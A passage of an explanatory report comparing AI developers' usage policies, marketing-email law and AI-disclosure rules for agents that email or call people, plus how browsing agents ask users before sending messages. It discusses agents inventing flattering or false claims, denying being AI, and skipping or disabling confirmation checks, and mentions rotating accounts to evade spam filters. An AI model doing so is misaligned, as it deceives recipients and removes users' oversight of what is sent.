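The article also tells users not to "Bulk report people, users, or content through abuse reporting systems". Bulk reporting is most likely to harm the person reported, who may lose an account because a platform received hundreds of complaints. But the wording has no exception for accurate reports, so a handbag maker that has an agent report 300 listings for counterfeit bags would break the rule as written. Anthropic probably didn't mean to prohibit this, because the heading refers to abuse, but the handbag maker would be taking a small risk.

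The article's clearest rule on bulk email comes from another example, about creating or managing several accounts. Whether this is allowed depends on the user's purpose. A business can have separate email accounts for sales and support, but it cannot use several accounts "to evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards". That would include dividing 400 emails among eight accounts to stay below a provider's daily limit.

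Anthropic also restricts how a sender finds recipients. The article forbids "mass surveillance across multiple websites or platforms to send communications". This would cover an agent that watched thousands of people's posts for signs of debt and then offered them loans. It probably wouldn't cover one that copied an address from each of 400 companies' contact pages, because reading a contact page is hardly surveillance. The usage policy also bans collecting "non-public contact details" without permission, so the user could not take the addresses from a leaked customer database.

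### What the law requires of marketing emails

American and European law start from opposite positions. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business send advertising emails to strangers without asking them first. The emails must meet several conditions:

- The header, which shows where the message comes from, must be truthful.
- The subject line must not mislead the recipient about the content.
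- The email must make clear that it is an advertisement and include a postal address.
- The recipient must have a working way to opt out, which the sender has to keep available for at least 30 days.
- The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out.

Each email that breaks these rules can cost the sender more than $50,000. The Federal Trade Commission, state authorities and internet providers can enforce the Act, but an ordinary recipient can't sue under it.

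The Act applies even to a single email if its main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It doesn't apply to a political appeal or, normally, to a job enquiry, however many people receive it. Penalties for unlawful emails can be higher if software harvested the recipients' addresses from certain websites or registered the accounts that sent the emails, and an agent could easily do both.

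The UK generally requires consent before the first marketing email. Its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 protect "individual subscribers", who include sole traders and most partnerships as well as private individuals. Businesses may email their own customers about similar products without this consent, provided the customers can easily refuse.

Companies and other corporate bodies don't have this protection. A British business can email an unsolicited advertisement to a limited company, but it must not hide its identity and must give an address for opt-outs. If the email goes to a named employee, that person can object under data-protection law to the use of their details for direct marketing, and the sender must then stop.

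The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires consent for marketing emails to individuals, with a similar exception for existing customers, and lets each member state decide how to protect companies. Germany generally requires consent for marketing emails to companies too. Its Federal Court of Justice held in 2009 that even one advertising email to a business could be unlawful without consent.

All three developers forbid illegal use, so these laws partly make up for the missing definition of spam. An agent that emails an advertisement to a self-employed plumber in Bristol without his consent probably puts its user in breach of the developer's policy, whether or not one email counts as spam. The same email to a plumber in Ohio would be legal if it met the American conditions. The user therefore has to know where each recipient is and, in Britain, what kind of business he runs, and often can't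 tell either from an email address.

| Rule | Does consent matter? | Does the number matter? | Does the content matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on "spam" | They don't say | They don't say | They list spam near fraud or phishing, without limiting it to deception |
| Amazon's cloud policy | Yes | Yes, but with no figure | No |
| Microsoft's Services Agreement | Yes, or whether the message is wanted | Yes, but with no figure | No |
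| Spamhaus | Yes | Only whether the message would suit many others | Only how far it concerns the recipient |
| CAN-SPAM Act | Not for the first email, but an opt-out binds the sender | No | Yes, it must be commercial |
| UK regulations | Yes, for individuals, sole traders and most partnerships | No | Yes, it must be marketing |

### Political messages

OpenAI gives far more detail about political messages than about commercial ones. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban on such campaigning covers emails, texts, direct messages and robocalls, and it applies to all users, including official campaigns.

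OpenAI prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Users also may not ask its models which voter should receive which message, or connect campaign content to another company's distribution tools. As a test, the article suggests that a campaign ask whether it is building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or that automates sending them.

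Under OpenAI's policy, a volunteer who wants her neighbours to vote for a new school tax can ask ChatGPT to help her plan a public meeting or write the speech she will give there, but she cannot have an agent email 60 neighbours with different arguments for parents and pensioners. Sending the agent's emails by hand would probably still break the policy, because it bans creating such messages as well as distributing them automatically. A single email to a friend seems to be allowed because it isn't "scaled", but OpenAI doesn't say what counts as scaled.

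If the same volunteer ran a gardening business and wanted to offer those 60 neighbours a discount, the only relevant term in the policy would be "spam". OpenAI says it treats politics differently because it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". On this view, a large number of easily produced campaign messages is a risk even if each one is true. Human review therefore doesn't make the messages acceptable, because a reviewer can correct an error in an email but doesn't reduce the number of emails.

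Anthropic once had a similar position. In June 2024 it banned users from advocating for a particular candidate, party, issue or position, and from lobbying officials. It relaxed this ban in August 2025, after users complained that the rules also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic said the broad ban had been appropriate because of the unknown risks of AI-generated political content. It kept a ban on personalised targeting of voters until November 2026.

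According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI* (2026), the ban on using individual data could have blocked harmless work such as sending ballot cure notices. These notices tell voters that there is a problem with their postal ballot, such as a missing signature, and how to fix it. Each notice is useless unless it goes to the right voter, so sending it requires individual data.

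Accounts of what Anthropic still forbids differ slightly. Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic* reports that campaigns still can't use people's personal data to target voters, while Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* refers more narrowly to "misuse of personal data". The narrower account fits the policy better, because the policy has no general ban on using personal data lawfully, and a ballot cure notice has to use it.

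Anthropic's current policy forbids mass automated calls and messages to voters or officials if they hide that a machine produced them. It also forbids false information about candidates or voting, and hiding who paid for a message meant to influence public opinion. Anthropic summarises its election rules as a ban on "deceptive political campaigns". A campaign that sends 50,000 truthful, personalised messages labelled as AI-written does not appear to break these rules, but OpenAI would forbid it outright.

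Anthropic's approach lets a small campaign do what a large one could already do with paid staff. It also requires users to be honest, which they should be anyway. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether a message misleads voters, and it protects people from a high volume of messages that Anthropic's election rules allow. But it also blocks the school volunteer's messages to 60 neighbours, which are unlikely to harm democracy.

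OpenAI's rule also allows some of the useful work that led Anthropic to change its policy. A neutral notice about a missing signature supports no candidate, so it isn't campaigning under OpenAI's definition. The notice would count as campaigning if a party sent it only to its own supporters and urged them to make sure its candidate won.

Anthropic's general ban on spam still applies to politics, so the campaign with 50,000 labelled messages may have followed the election rules but broken the spam ban. Amazon's definition of spam would cover these messages if the voters hadn't asked for them. American email law wouldn't cover them, because they aren't commercial. In Britain, the data-protection regulator treats appeals for votes as direct marketing, and a tribunal agreed in 2006 in a case about the Scottish National Party's recorded phone calls. A party there would need voters' consent before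 emailing them, and emailing them without it would also break Anthropic's ban on illegal use.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about messages to officials. Its usage policies forbid both lobbying and campaigning, but the help article explains only campaigning. A resident who wants an agent to ask 30 councillors to save a bus route can't tell from the article whether this counts as lobbying. Anthropic's policy probably allows it if the messages are honest and don't hide that an AI wrote them.

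### One email to a professor

Suppose a student in Lyon asks her agent to email a professor in Edinburgh to ask whether he will have a place for a doctoral student next year. The email is unsolicited, but it is a single message that advertises nothing, and universities publish professors' addresses partly so that people can write to them. Neither the developers' rules on spam nor the laws on marketing emails plausibly cover it.

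The agent could still cause a problem if it tries to charm the professor by writing that the student has read the professor's latest book "with great admiration" when she has never opened it. Human applicants tell this lie too, but a student whose agent tells it may not know. OpenAI bans "deceit" without saying how serious it must be, so the false compliment is closer to a violation than the email itself. A developer is very unlikely to punish anyone for it, but the student may be embarrassed if the professor asks her about the book.

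If the student were selling a transcription app, the email would be an advertisement. British law still wouldn't require consent, because the university, not the professor, is the subscriber, but she would have to identify herself and give an address for opt-outs. She would probably need consent to email a professor in Berlin. Amazon and Microsoft wouldn't call either email spam, because one message isn't a mass mailing, but the professor might well do so, especially if other sellers' agents had written to him that morning.

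### 400 tailored job enquiries

Suppose an unemployed accountant gives his agent a list of 400 small firms and tells it to read each firm's website, then write and send a letter explaining why he would suit that firm. The letters resemble spam because they are unsolicited and sent in bulk, but each one is different and he sincerely wants a job.

Amazon's definition might cover the letters, because they are unsolicited and there are a lot of them. Under the Spamhaus test, they would not be spam if each really concerned the firm that received it, but they would be spam if 390 of them praised the firm's "impressive values" and then continued with the same four paragraphs. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't clearly support either answer.

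The case for allowing the letters is that each firm gets only one and can delete it in seconds. A firm is no worse off than if the accountant had spent a month writing the letters himself. But a tailored letter used to show that the applicant was seriously interested, because it took him an hour to write. A manager who still assumes this may spend time replying to someone who has never heard of her firm, or even arrange an interview. The letters are probably not spam if each one is really tailored to the firm and the agent doesn't follow up with firms that don't reply, but a cautious user would start by sending 20.

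A driver whose agent asks sixty garages for a quote is easier to defend. The garages invite such requests through their forms, so the requests are hardly unsolicited, even if the driver needs only one repair.

OpenAI's requirement that a human review high-stakes "submissions" also covers employment, and it may matter more to the accountant than the ban on spam. A letter asking whether a firm is hiring probably isn't important enough to need review, but a formal application may be, particularly if it includes declarations about his qualifications. Reading 400 applications at three minutes each would take him 20 hours, and he wanted to avoid that work.

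Anthropic's requirements for employment uses apply to decisions about candidates, such as screening or rejecting them, so they don't require the accountant to have his own letters reviewed. But Anthropic also forbids users to "misrepresent professional credentials". An agent tailoring each letter might falsely describe him as a payroll specialist to one firm and a charity specialist to the next. The accountant is responsible for both claims, even if he didn't know about them when the letters were sent.

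A small change in his request could also change which law applies. If the agent added that he is available for freelance bookkeeping, he would be promoting a service, and the letters would start to look like marketing. Some of the 400 firms are probably sole traders or partnerships, and under British law he would need their consent.

### 400 identical sales pitches

Suppose a Texas company that sells appointment software to dentists tells an agent to find 400 dental practices and email each the same pitch. The emails are unsolicited, bulk and commercial, so they meet Amazon's and Microsoft's definitions of spam and almost any ordinary one. If Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's bans cover any honest messages, they should cover these.

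In the company's favor, American law permits the emails if they are truthful, include a postal address and let the dentists opt out, and businesses have found customers this way for decades. The developers don't seem to object to unsolicited selling as such. In early 2026 Anthropic published a sales plugin for Claude whose tasks included drafting outreach to possible customers. A salesperson who uses it to write one pitch is doing what Anthropic intended. Anthropic hasn't said at what point between one pitch and 400 identical ones the pitches become spam.

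The company would have a weaker case in Britain, where many dentists are sole traders or work in partnerships. It would need their consent even if the email included a postal address.

The agent could make the pitches look less like spam by wording each one differently. This wouldn't benefit the dentists, who would still receive the same offer. If the aim is to get past an email provider's spam filter, the company may also break Anthropic's ban on circumventing the guardrails of other platforms. Splitting the pitches among several accounts to get past the filter would match the example in Anthropic's article on agents. Sellers of cold-emailing software openly advertise this technique as "inbox rotation", so a user could easily think it was normal.

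Other common sales tricks are clearer violations. An email from "Emily in partnerships" breaks Anthropic's rule on fake personas if the company invented Emily to mislead dentists about who is writing. A subject line that begins with "Re:", as if replying to the dentist, may break American law as well as the developers' bans on deception.

Suppose one dentist replies "No thanks, please don't write again" but ignores the unsubscribe link. The CAN-SPAM Act protects people who opt out in the way the email specifies, so the company might argue that the reply doesn't count. An older mailing program might never have detected the reply, but an agent that reads the inbox can understand it, so the company would have trouble justifying another pitch.

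## Telling the recipient that an AI is writing or calling

When a dentist replies "No thanks" to a sales pitch, an AI agent may be the only reader, though the dentist probably assumes that a person at the company will see the reply. A developer's rules can address this by forbidding claims that an agent is human, forbidding users to conceal the AI's role, or requiring the agent to say that it is an AI before anyone asks.

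Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to book her parents a room at a guesthouse, and the agent emails the owner. If he asks whether he is writing to a person and the agent says yes, it has claimed to be human. If it dodges the question, or deletes a footer that labels its emails as AI-written, it is concealing its role. If he never asks and the agent never says it is an AI, only a rule requiring it to say so unprompted would help him.

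| Duty | Document | What the clause covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not to claim to be human | Anthropic's usage policy | Impersonation and fake personas that make people think they are dealing with a human |
| Not to claim to be human | Google's generative AI policy | Claiming that content "was created solely by a human, in order to deceive" |
| Not to claim to be human | Meta's Llama 4 policy (2025) | Presenting the model's output as human-generated |
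| Not to conceal the AI's role | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent page (2025) | "Misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions" |
| Not to conceal the AI's role | Anthropic's usage policy | Mass calls and messages to voters or officials |
| To announce it unasked | Anthropic's usage policy | Consumer-facing chatbots and agents that communicate with "external users", and AI advice or decisions in high-risk areas |
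| To announce it unasked | OpenAI's text-to-speech guide (2025) | Synthetic voices that end users hear |

### Lying and staying silent

Anthropic's main clause on claiming to be human bars users from impersonating people or creating fake personas to "convince people they are interacting with a human when they are not", though it allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. An agent that uses no false name but tells the owner "yes, I'm a person" fits this wording poorly and is closer to "bots that claim to be human", an example in Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, so it should refuse to lie to the owner about this even if its user wants it to.

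Google's clause is easier to satisfy. It applies only to claims about how content was made, and only if they are meant to deceive, so a user who says nothing about the AI doesn't violate it. The word "solely" also allows a user to say truthfully that she wrote an email with some help. A calling agent that says it is human is making a claim about itself, not its content, but Google could still treat the lie as one of the "other deceptive actions" it forbids.

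OpenAI's agent page has the broadest ban on concealment, but it may be out of date. The company's current usage policies ban "deceit" and "impersonation". Those terms cover an agent that lies about being human, but they are a poor fit for one that doesn't mention it is an AI.

OpenAI has been stricter about voices. In October 2024, it launched its Realtime API, which lets developers build agents that talk, and told developers to let users know they were interacting with AI unless the context made this obvious. Its 2025 text-to-speech guide required developers to tell end users that the voice they were hearing was AI-generated. A person who answers the phone hears the voice, so she could plausibly count as an end user even if she has never heard of the app.

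The rules on impersonation protect the person whose name the agent uses, rather than the recipient. Anthropic's article on agents forbids impersonating individuals "without their consent", and OpenAI's agent page has a similar rule that also covers organisations. The woman in Cork can therefore let her agent write as her, but not as her father's doctor without the doctor's consent. The guesthouse owner's consent isn't required in either case.

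### Is a stranger an "external user"?

Anthropic's usage policy requires "consumer-facing chatbots or AI agents that communicate directly with external users" to disclose that they are AI. The policy doesn't define "external". If the term includes strangers the agent contacts, the agent has to tell them it is an AI. Otherwise, it doesn't have to say so, as long as it doesn't pretend to be human.

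There is a reasonable case for including the recipient. The clause mentions agents as well as chatbots, and agents often write to people who have never used the product. "External" suggests someone other than the person who runs the agent. Once the recipient replies, he may also fit Anthropic's broad definition of a user. He needs the information more than the woman in Cork, who already knows she is using an AI.

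But under that definition the owner would become a user only by replying, although the clause requires disclosure from the start. The clause also allows the disclosure to appear either at the beginning of a "chat session" or "in the product interface". Someone who opens a company's chatbot would see a disclosure in either place, but the owner has only an email, so a label inside the agent's app would satisfy the clause without reaching him.

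Anthropic's older documents also support the narrower meaning. An earlier version of its policy required disclosure from a business whose "external customers or users interact directly with our products". "External" apparently distinguished a business's customers from its staff. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* likewise describes new disclosure requirements for organisations that use its tools. These requirements don't seem intended for someone booking a room for her parents.

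In the current policy's clause on agents, Anthropic wrote "external users", but it used "individual" elsewhere in the policy, where it clearly meant to protect people who aren't users. If AI produces a recommendation in a high-risk area such as housing or employment, the policy requires that the "individual" who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision be told. A rejected tenant must be told even if he has never used the landlord's software.

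The text therefore supports the narrow reading for a stranger who gets one email from somebody's personal agent. The answer changes if a hotel chain uses an agent to message its own guests about their arrival, because the guests are the chain's customers, they are likely to write back, and the exchange looks much like a chat session. A business in doubt should disclose anyway, since disclosure takes one sentence and the policy doesn't require the business to name Claude or Anthropic.

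### An email under the user's own name

If the woman in Cork asks a chatbot to draft the email, reads it, and sends it from her own account, she probably doesn't have to mention the AI. Anthropic's disclosure rule applies to agents that communicate "directly", and here she does the communicating. Google's clause doesn't apply because signing an email isn't a claim to have chosen its words; people have long signed letters that secretaries or lawyers wrote.

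Only OpenAI's agent page raises a difficulty, because it prohibits "concealing the role of AI technology in tasks." The better reading is that she may leave out that AI drafted the email but may not tell the owner that she wrote every word herself. Concealing a fact usually takes more than leaving it out, and if the rule covered omissions, almost every email polished with AI would violate it.

A covering email also differs from work that someone submits as their own. Anthropic forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". A student could have Claude polish her email to a professor without saying so, but if Claude also helped with the writing sample she attaches, she may need to disclose that.

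Not disclosing the AI is harder to justify if the agent writes and sends the emails itself, signs them with the woman's name, and she reads none of them. It still counts in favour of silence that the name is real, she agreed to its use, and the booking is for her parents. But signing with her name implies to the owner that she is writing. If he asks how her father is recovering from his operation and the agent thanks him warmly for his concern, he may think he is getting to know her.

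Anthropic's usage policy forbids impersonating real people to convince others that they are interacting with a human. Unlike Anthropic's article on agents, the policy doesn't make an exception when the person impersonated has consented, so the ban arguably covers an agent that keeps up a personal correspondence in its user's name. The ban is much harder to apply to a single question about a ground-floor room, because the agent is only trying to convince the owner that somebody wants to book. Adding "Sent by her AI agent" under the woman's name would remove the doubt in both cases.

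### What European law requires

EU law protects the owner in Porto more clearly. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In 2026, a law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not this duty, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

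In the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, one condition for requiring notice is that the AI communicates with the person directly, not through a human intermediary. An email that the woman in Cork herself sends therefore needs no notice under this rule, even if AI wrote all of it. Another condition is that the system is designed for a genuine two-way exchange. An agent that reads the owner's reply and answers it meets this condition, but a program that sends 400 pitches and ignores the answers may not, so the crudest spam could be exempt.

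The European Commission's guidelines require an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The duty doesn't depend on the recipient being a customer. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reads the May draft as covering third parties whom an agent encounters along the way. *Transparency for AI agents*, from the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, gives the example of an agent that books hotels by email, which must disclose itself because the hotel may not realise it is dealing with a bot.

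The exception for obvious cases won't help many agents. The guidelines reserve it for situations with "almost no doubt left", and it isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that a notice in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant" isn't enough either. A message signed "Kind regards, Maeve's assistant" wouldn't tell the owner whether the assistant was a person or an AI.

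AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, suggests wording for this disclosure in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*. A text exchange can begin with "You are interacting with an AI system", a call with "I am an AI-powered assistant", and an email can carry a recognisable "AI" label. AKOS also expects a system to answer clearly when someone asks whether it is an AI. Google's calling feature already tells people that the call is automated.

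The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. They would apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.

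The woman in Cork has no duty under Article 50, because the duty to announce falls on the provider and the Act excludes personal use. If she told the agent to drop its notice, she might still break Anthropic's ban on bypassing the restrictions in its products. A business whose agent phones customers in a copy of the owner's voice probably has to label the call under the Act's separate rule on deepfakes.

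A provider that ignores Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the developers' policies, the Act lets the owner in Porto complain formally to the national authority that supervises the market, and he doesn't need a contract with anyone to do so.

### What California requires

California's bot law, in force since 2019, would rarely help someone in the owner's position. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the sender also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote. An agent that truthfully asks about a room without mentioning that it is an AI does none of this.

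Another obstacle is that the law defines a bot as an automated online account where almost none of the activity comes from a person. An email account that the woman in Cork shares with her agent, and still uses to write to her friends, doesn't obviously qualify. A seller can easily comply with the law, because anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have set a stronger rule, requiring bots to identify themselves at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In August 2025 a committee held the bill back, and it died. In September 2026 the governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), which covers customer service chatbots. Its official digest still describes the ban on misleading bots as existing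 law.

California is stricter about recorded phone calls. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the failed bill, a caller who uses an automatic dialling device must first have a person announce the call in a live, natural voice. That person must say who is calling and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording. If the rule applies to AI callers, an agent couldn't comply by introducing itself.

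### What a label does for the recipient

The European Commission says disclosure lets people make informed decisions about an interaction and judge how far to trust it. The guesthouse owner might ask the woman to confirm the booking herself before he turns away another guest. He might also check that her father really needs a ground-floor room, in case the agent made this up, and skip writing a long paragraph about his favourite restaurants. The EU guidelines require the notice to name her, which would also tell him whose booking it is. Anthropic's rule doesn't require her name or that of the developer, to whom he could complain.

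Telling customers that they are talking to an AI may make them less likely to buy. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as skilled human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was a machine. The study long predates current voice agents, and people may react differently now. Still, the result gives sellers a reason not to disclose, even though the customers who hung up may have had good reason to want to know.

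A message can still be unwelcome when it is labeled as AI-written. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was angry about an unsolicited thank-you email even though it was signed as Claude. If the Texas company labels its 400 sales pitches as AI-written, the dentists still have to delete them, and the label gives them no way to refuse the next one. A standard label would at least let the dentists filter out such emails automatically, but that gives the company another reason not to use it.

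## Browsing and email agents: the user's approval before a message is sent

A confirmation is a pause in which an agent asks its user to approve an action before carrying it out. It lets the user stop a sales pitch before it is sent, which the recipient can't do. The developers' usage policies require human review only for some high-stakes uses, so whether an agent asks before sending an ordinary email depends mainly on the product and its settings.

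### How a browser agent decides to ask

Imagine that the company behind the car-maintenance app builds its agent on Gemini, Google's family of models, and the driver wants a quote from a garage. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser, phone or computer, describes a loop of four steps:

1. The app sends the model the driver's request and a screenshot of the garage's website.
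2. The model proposes an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen, and gives a short reason for it. Google's safety system may classify the action as allowed, as needing confirmation (`require_confirmation`) or as blocked.
3. The app carries out an allowed action, asks the driver about one that needs confirmation, and should stop if the action is blocked.
4. The app sends the model a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

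An agent that works this way has no separate "send" command for Google to restrict. It sends a message by clicking a button or pressing Enter, actions it also uses for many harmless tasks. In many chat apps, it can type and send the text in a single action. The safety system has to detect when an action will send a message to another person, and it may sometimes fail to.

Google also recommends that developers give the model their own safety instructions, and it supplies a sample. An agent following the sample fills in everything and stops just before clicking "Send" or "Submit". This is a sensible place to stop because the user sees the finished message, whereas asking at the start would mean approving a message the agent hadn't written yet.

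The driver still depends on the app company, because the app does the clicking. When Google's system asks for confirmation, its reply already includes the button's position, so an app that ignored the request could still send the message. If the driver agrees, the app tells Google by setting the `safety_acknowledgement` field, but Google presumably can't verify that the driver agreed.

### What an app company can switch off

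Google sorts risky actions into seven categories. One of them, `COMMUNICATION_TOOL`, "restricts the agent from autonomously sending emails, chat messages, or drafts". The other six cover payments, sensitive records, new accounts, changes to files, privacy prompts and legal agreements. The description of `COMMUNICATION_TOOL` doesn't mention contact forms, so it's unclear whether it covers the driver's enquiry, which the garage will read much as it would an email.

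Developers can turn off some of these categories with a setting called `disabled_safety_policies`. Google's example turns off the category for changes to files, so that an agent can archive old logs without asking. Google says that developers can override "select policies", but it doesn't say whether communication is among them.

In September 2026, Google warned developers that an override only indicates their preference. The model may still ask for confirmation in some cases, so every app has to be able to handle that request. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, dates this note to 25 June 2026. The warning is about how the software behaves and doesn't mention the people who might receive unchecked messages.

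Google's contract with developers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), is stricter. The terms, in force since 23 March, say that developers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do and "will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation". Google Cloud's guide for customers, *Computer Use model and tool*, repeated this ban in June 2026 and described no setting for turning categories off.

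The ban and the setting are compatible because the setting reduces how often Google's system requests approval, and the contract requires the app company to pass any remaining requests to a person. But the garage receives an unreviewed message whether the app ignores a request or Google's system never makes one.

A programmer could also break the ban by accident. In May 2026, the sample code in Google's *Computer Use* printed a question and waited for the user to type yes or no. By October, Google had replaced it with a shorter sample that prints the safety system's explanation and continues without waiting for an answer. The code includes the comment "Prompt user for confirmation", so the programmer is evidently meant to add that step. If a programmer copied the sample unchanged, the agent would print the explanation for each risky message and then send it without the user's approval.

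### Gemini in Chrome and Gemini Spark

Most users never see these settings because they use a finished product. For example, Gemini in Chrome can carry out tasks through a feature called auto browse. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task". Gemini then "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends communications or submits web forms. The driver should therefore get a chance to check his enquiry, whether it goes by email or through the garage's form.

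Gemini may ask the user to take over for some steps, such as paying or creating an account. Google's examples of these steps don't include sending a message. That seems reasonable for a single enquiry, since making the driver click "Send" himself would protect him only slightly better than making him click "Confirm".

"Aims to" is not a promise that Gemini will always ask first. Google calls auto browse experimental and says its safeguards don't guarantee protection. It also tells users they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes". If Gemini skips the confirmation and sends the garage a muddled message, Google holds the driver responsible for it.

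Google limits subscribers to 20 auto browse tasks a day on its Pro plan and 200 on its Ultra plan. These limits do little to protect recipients because they apply to tasks rather than messages, and a driver could request quotes from sixty garages in one task. The help page doesn't say whether he would have to approve the sixty requests one by one or could approve them all at once.

Gemini Spark is a Google agent that can use the user's own copy of Chrome or a remote browser, which keeps working after the user shuts their laptop. On each device, Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark needs to browse, and Spark then asks before every task that involves browsing. The user gives these approvals before seeing what Spark will write. When Spark works through the user's Chrome, the confirmations in Chrome's auto browse feature should cover the message. It is less clear that they apply in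 the remote browser, where the user is also least likely to be watching.

### ChatGPT and standing approval

OpenAI gives users more control over when ChatGPT asks, including ways to stop it asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for connected apps such as an email account:

- "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not make changes without asking.
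- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes without asking.
- "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts for everything the app supports, and OpenAI says it carries elevated risk.

OpenAI says an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its first example is "Sending an email, message, comment, or invitation". An email is hard to take back, so it meets the last criterion. The criteria don't include whether the recipient wants the message.

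A user can probably give ChatGPT standing permission to send email in some cases. OpenAI leaves "Allow all actions" out of its standard account-wide settings, but says it may be available for an individual app or account. Some prompts also include an "Always allow" button, though not for actions that need additional safety review or for members of a company's managed workspace. A user with a personal email account can find out whether standing permission is available by checking the options ChatGPT offers for that account.

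Users can easily approve a message without reading it. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a dialog box that explained what ChatGPT was about to do and offered "Allow" and "Deny". The reporter had to click "Details" to see the exact email. He did so before clicking "Allow", but someone who approves many emails may well skip that step.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT send texts through Apple's Messages app on a Mac. Unlike a dot, which can text only its own user, ChatGPT can use it to text the user's friends, customers or landlord. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), the user has to approve each message and its recipients by default, but can also choose "Always allow sending to this chat". 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT update adds Apple Messages integration on Mac* advises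 users to be careful about granting that permission.

Permission for one chat is safer for strangers than permission for a whole email account, because ChatGPT can't use it to write to anyone new. But it doesn't limit how many messages ChatGPT can send to the people already in that chat. If the tenant in Leeds gave this permission for his conversation with the landlord, she could receive the repeated messages that harassment rules try to prevent.

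The plugin also affects people before ChatGPT sends them anything. Fortune (2026) reported that a user who installs it lets the AI search years of conversations, although the other people in them never consented. A man interviewed for the article pointed out that nobody would notify his contacts. The landlord has no say in whether the tenant's agent may read or answer her texts.

Companies can also turn off some confirmations in workspace agents, which they build for themselves in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agent's author decides this, and may not be the person using the agent. A marketing manager could build an agent that never asks for confirmation, and a new employee could use it without knowing that most agents do.

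OpenAI also lets authors restrict an agent's email to recipients at a particular domain, such as the company's own. This protects outsiders better than a confirmation does. If the Texas software company restricted its agent to the company's domain, the agent couldn't email dentists through that connection, even if a salesman clicked "Allow". But the restriction is optional, so a company that wants to email dentists won't use it.

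### Anthropic and Microsoft

When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, it said Claude would ask the user before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. An email to a garage might count as sharing personal data if it included the driver's phone number, but a reminder to a landlord would not fit any of these examples well. Anthropic also offered an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

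In January 2026, Anthropic used an even broader description for Cowork, its desktop agent, saying that Claude would ask before any significant action. A user probably wouldn't consider another polite reminder significant, but a recipient who has already received many may. Both descriptions come from launch announcements, so they are weak evidence of how the current versions behave.

Microsoft was more specific about Fara-7B, a small browser agent that it released for download in November 2025. Microsoft trained the model to stop at "critical points", where it needs the user's personal data or consent before an irreversible step, such as sending an email. Developers don't have to add a separate check to get this behaviour, but if they haven't added one and the model fails to recognise a critical point, the email will be sent without the user's approval.

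| Product | Does it ask before a message? | Can someone approve messages in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps built on Gemini's computer use | When Google's safety system requires it | The developer can disable some checks, but Google doesn't say whether these include communication |
| Gemini in Chrome | Google aims for it to ask | The user approves a plan, but the help page doesn't offer standing approval for messages |
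| Gemini Spark | Before each browsing task, and probably before messages in the user's own Chrome | As for Gemini in Chrome, though the remote browser is less clear |
| ChatGPT with a connected email account | Depends on the permission level | Possibly, through "Allow all actions" |
| ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin | Yes, by default | Yes, for one chat at a time |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Yes, by default | Yes, the agent's author can change the default |

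### How reliably agents ask

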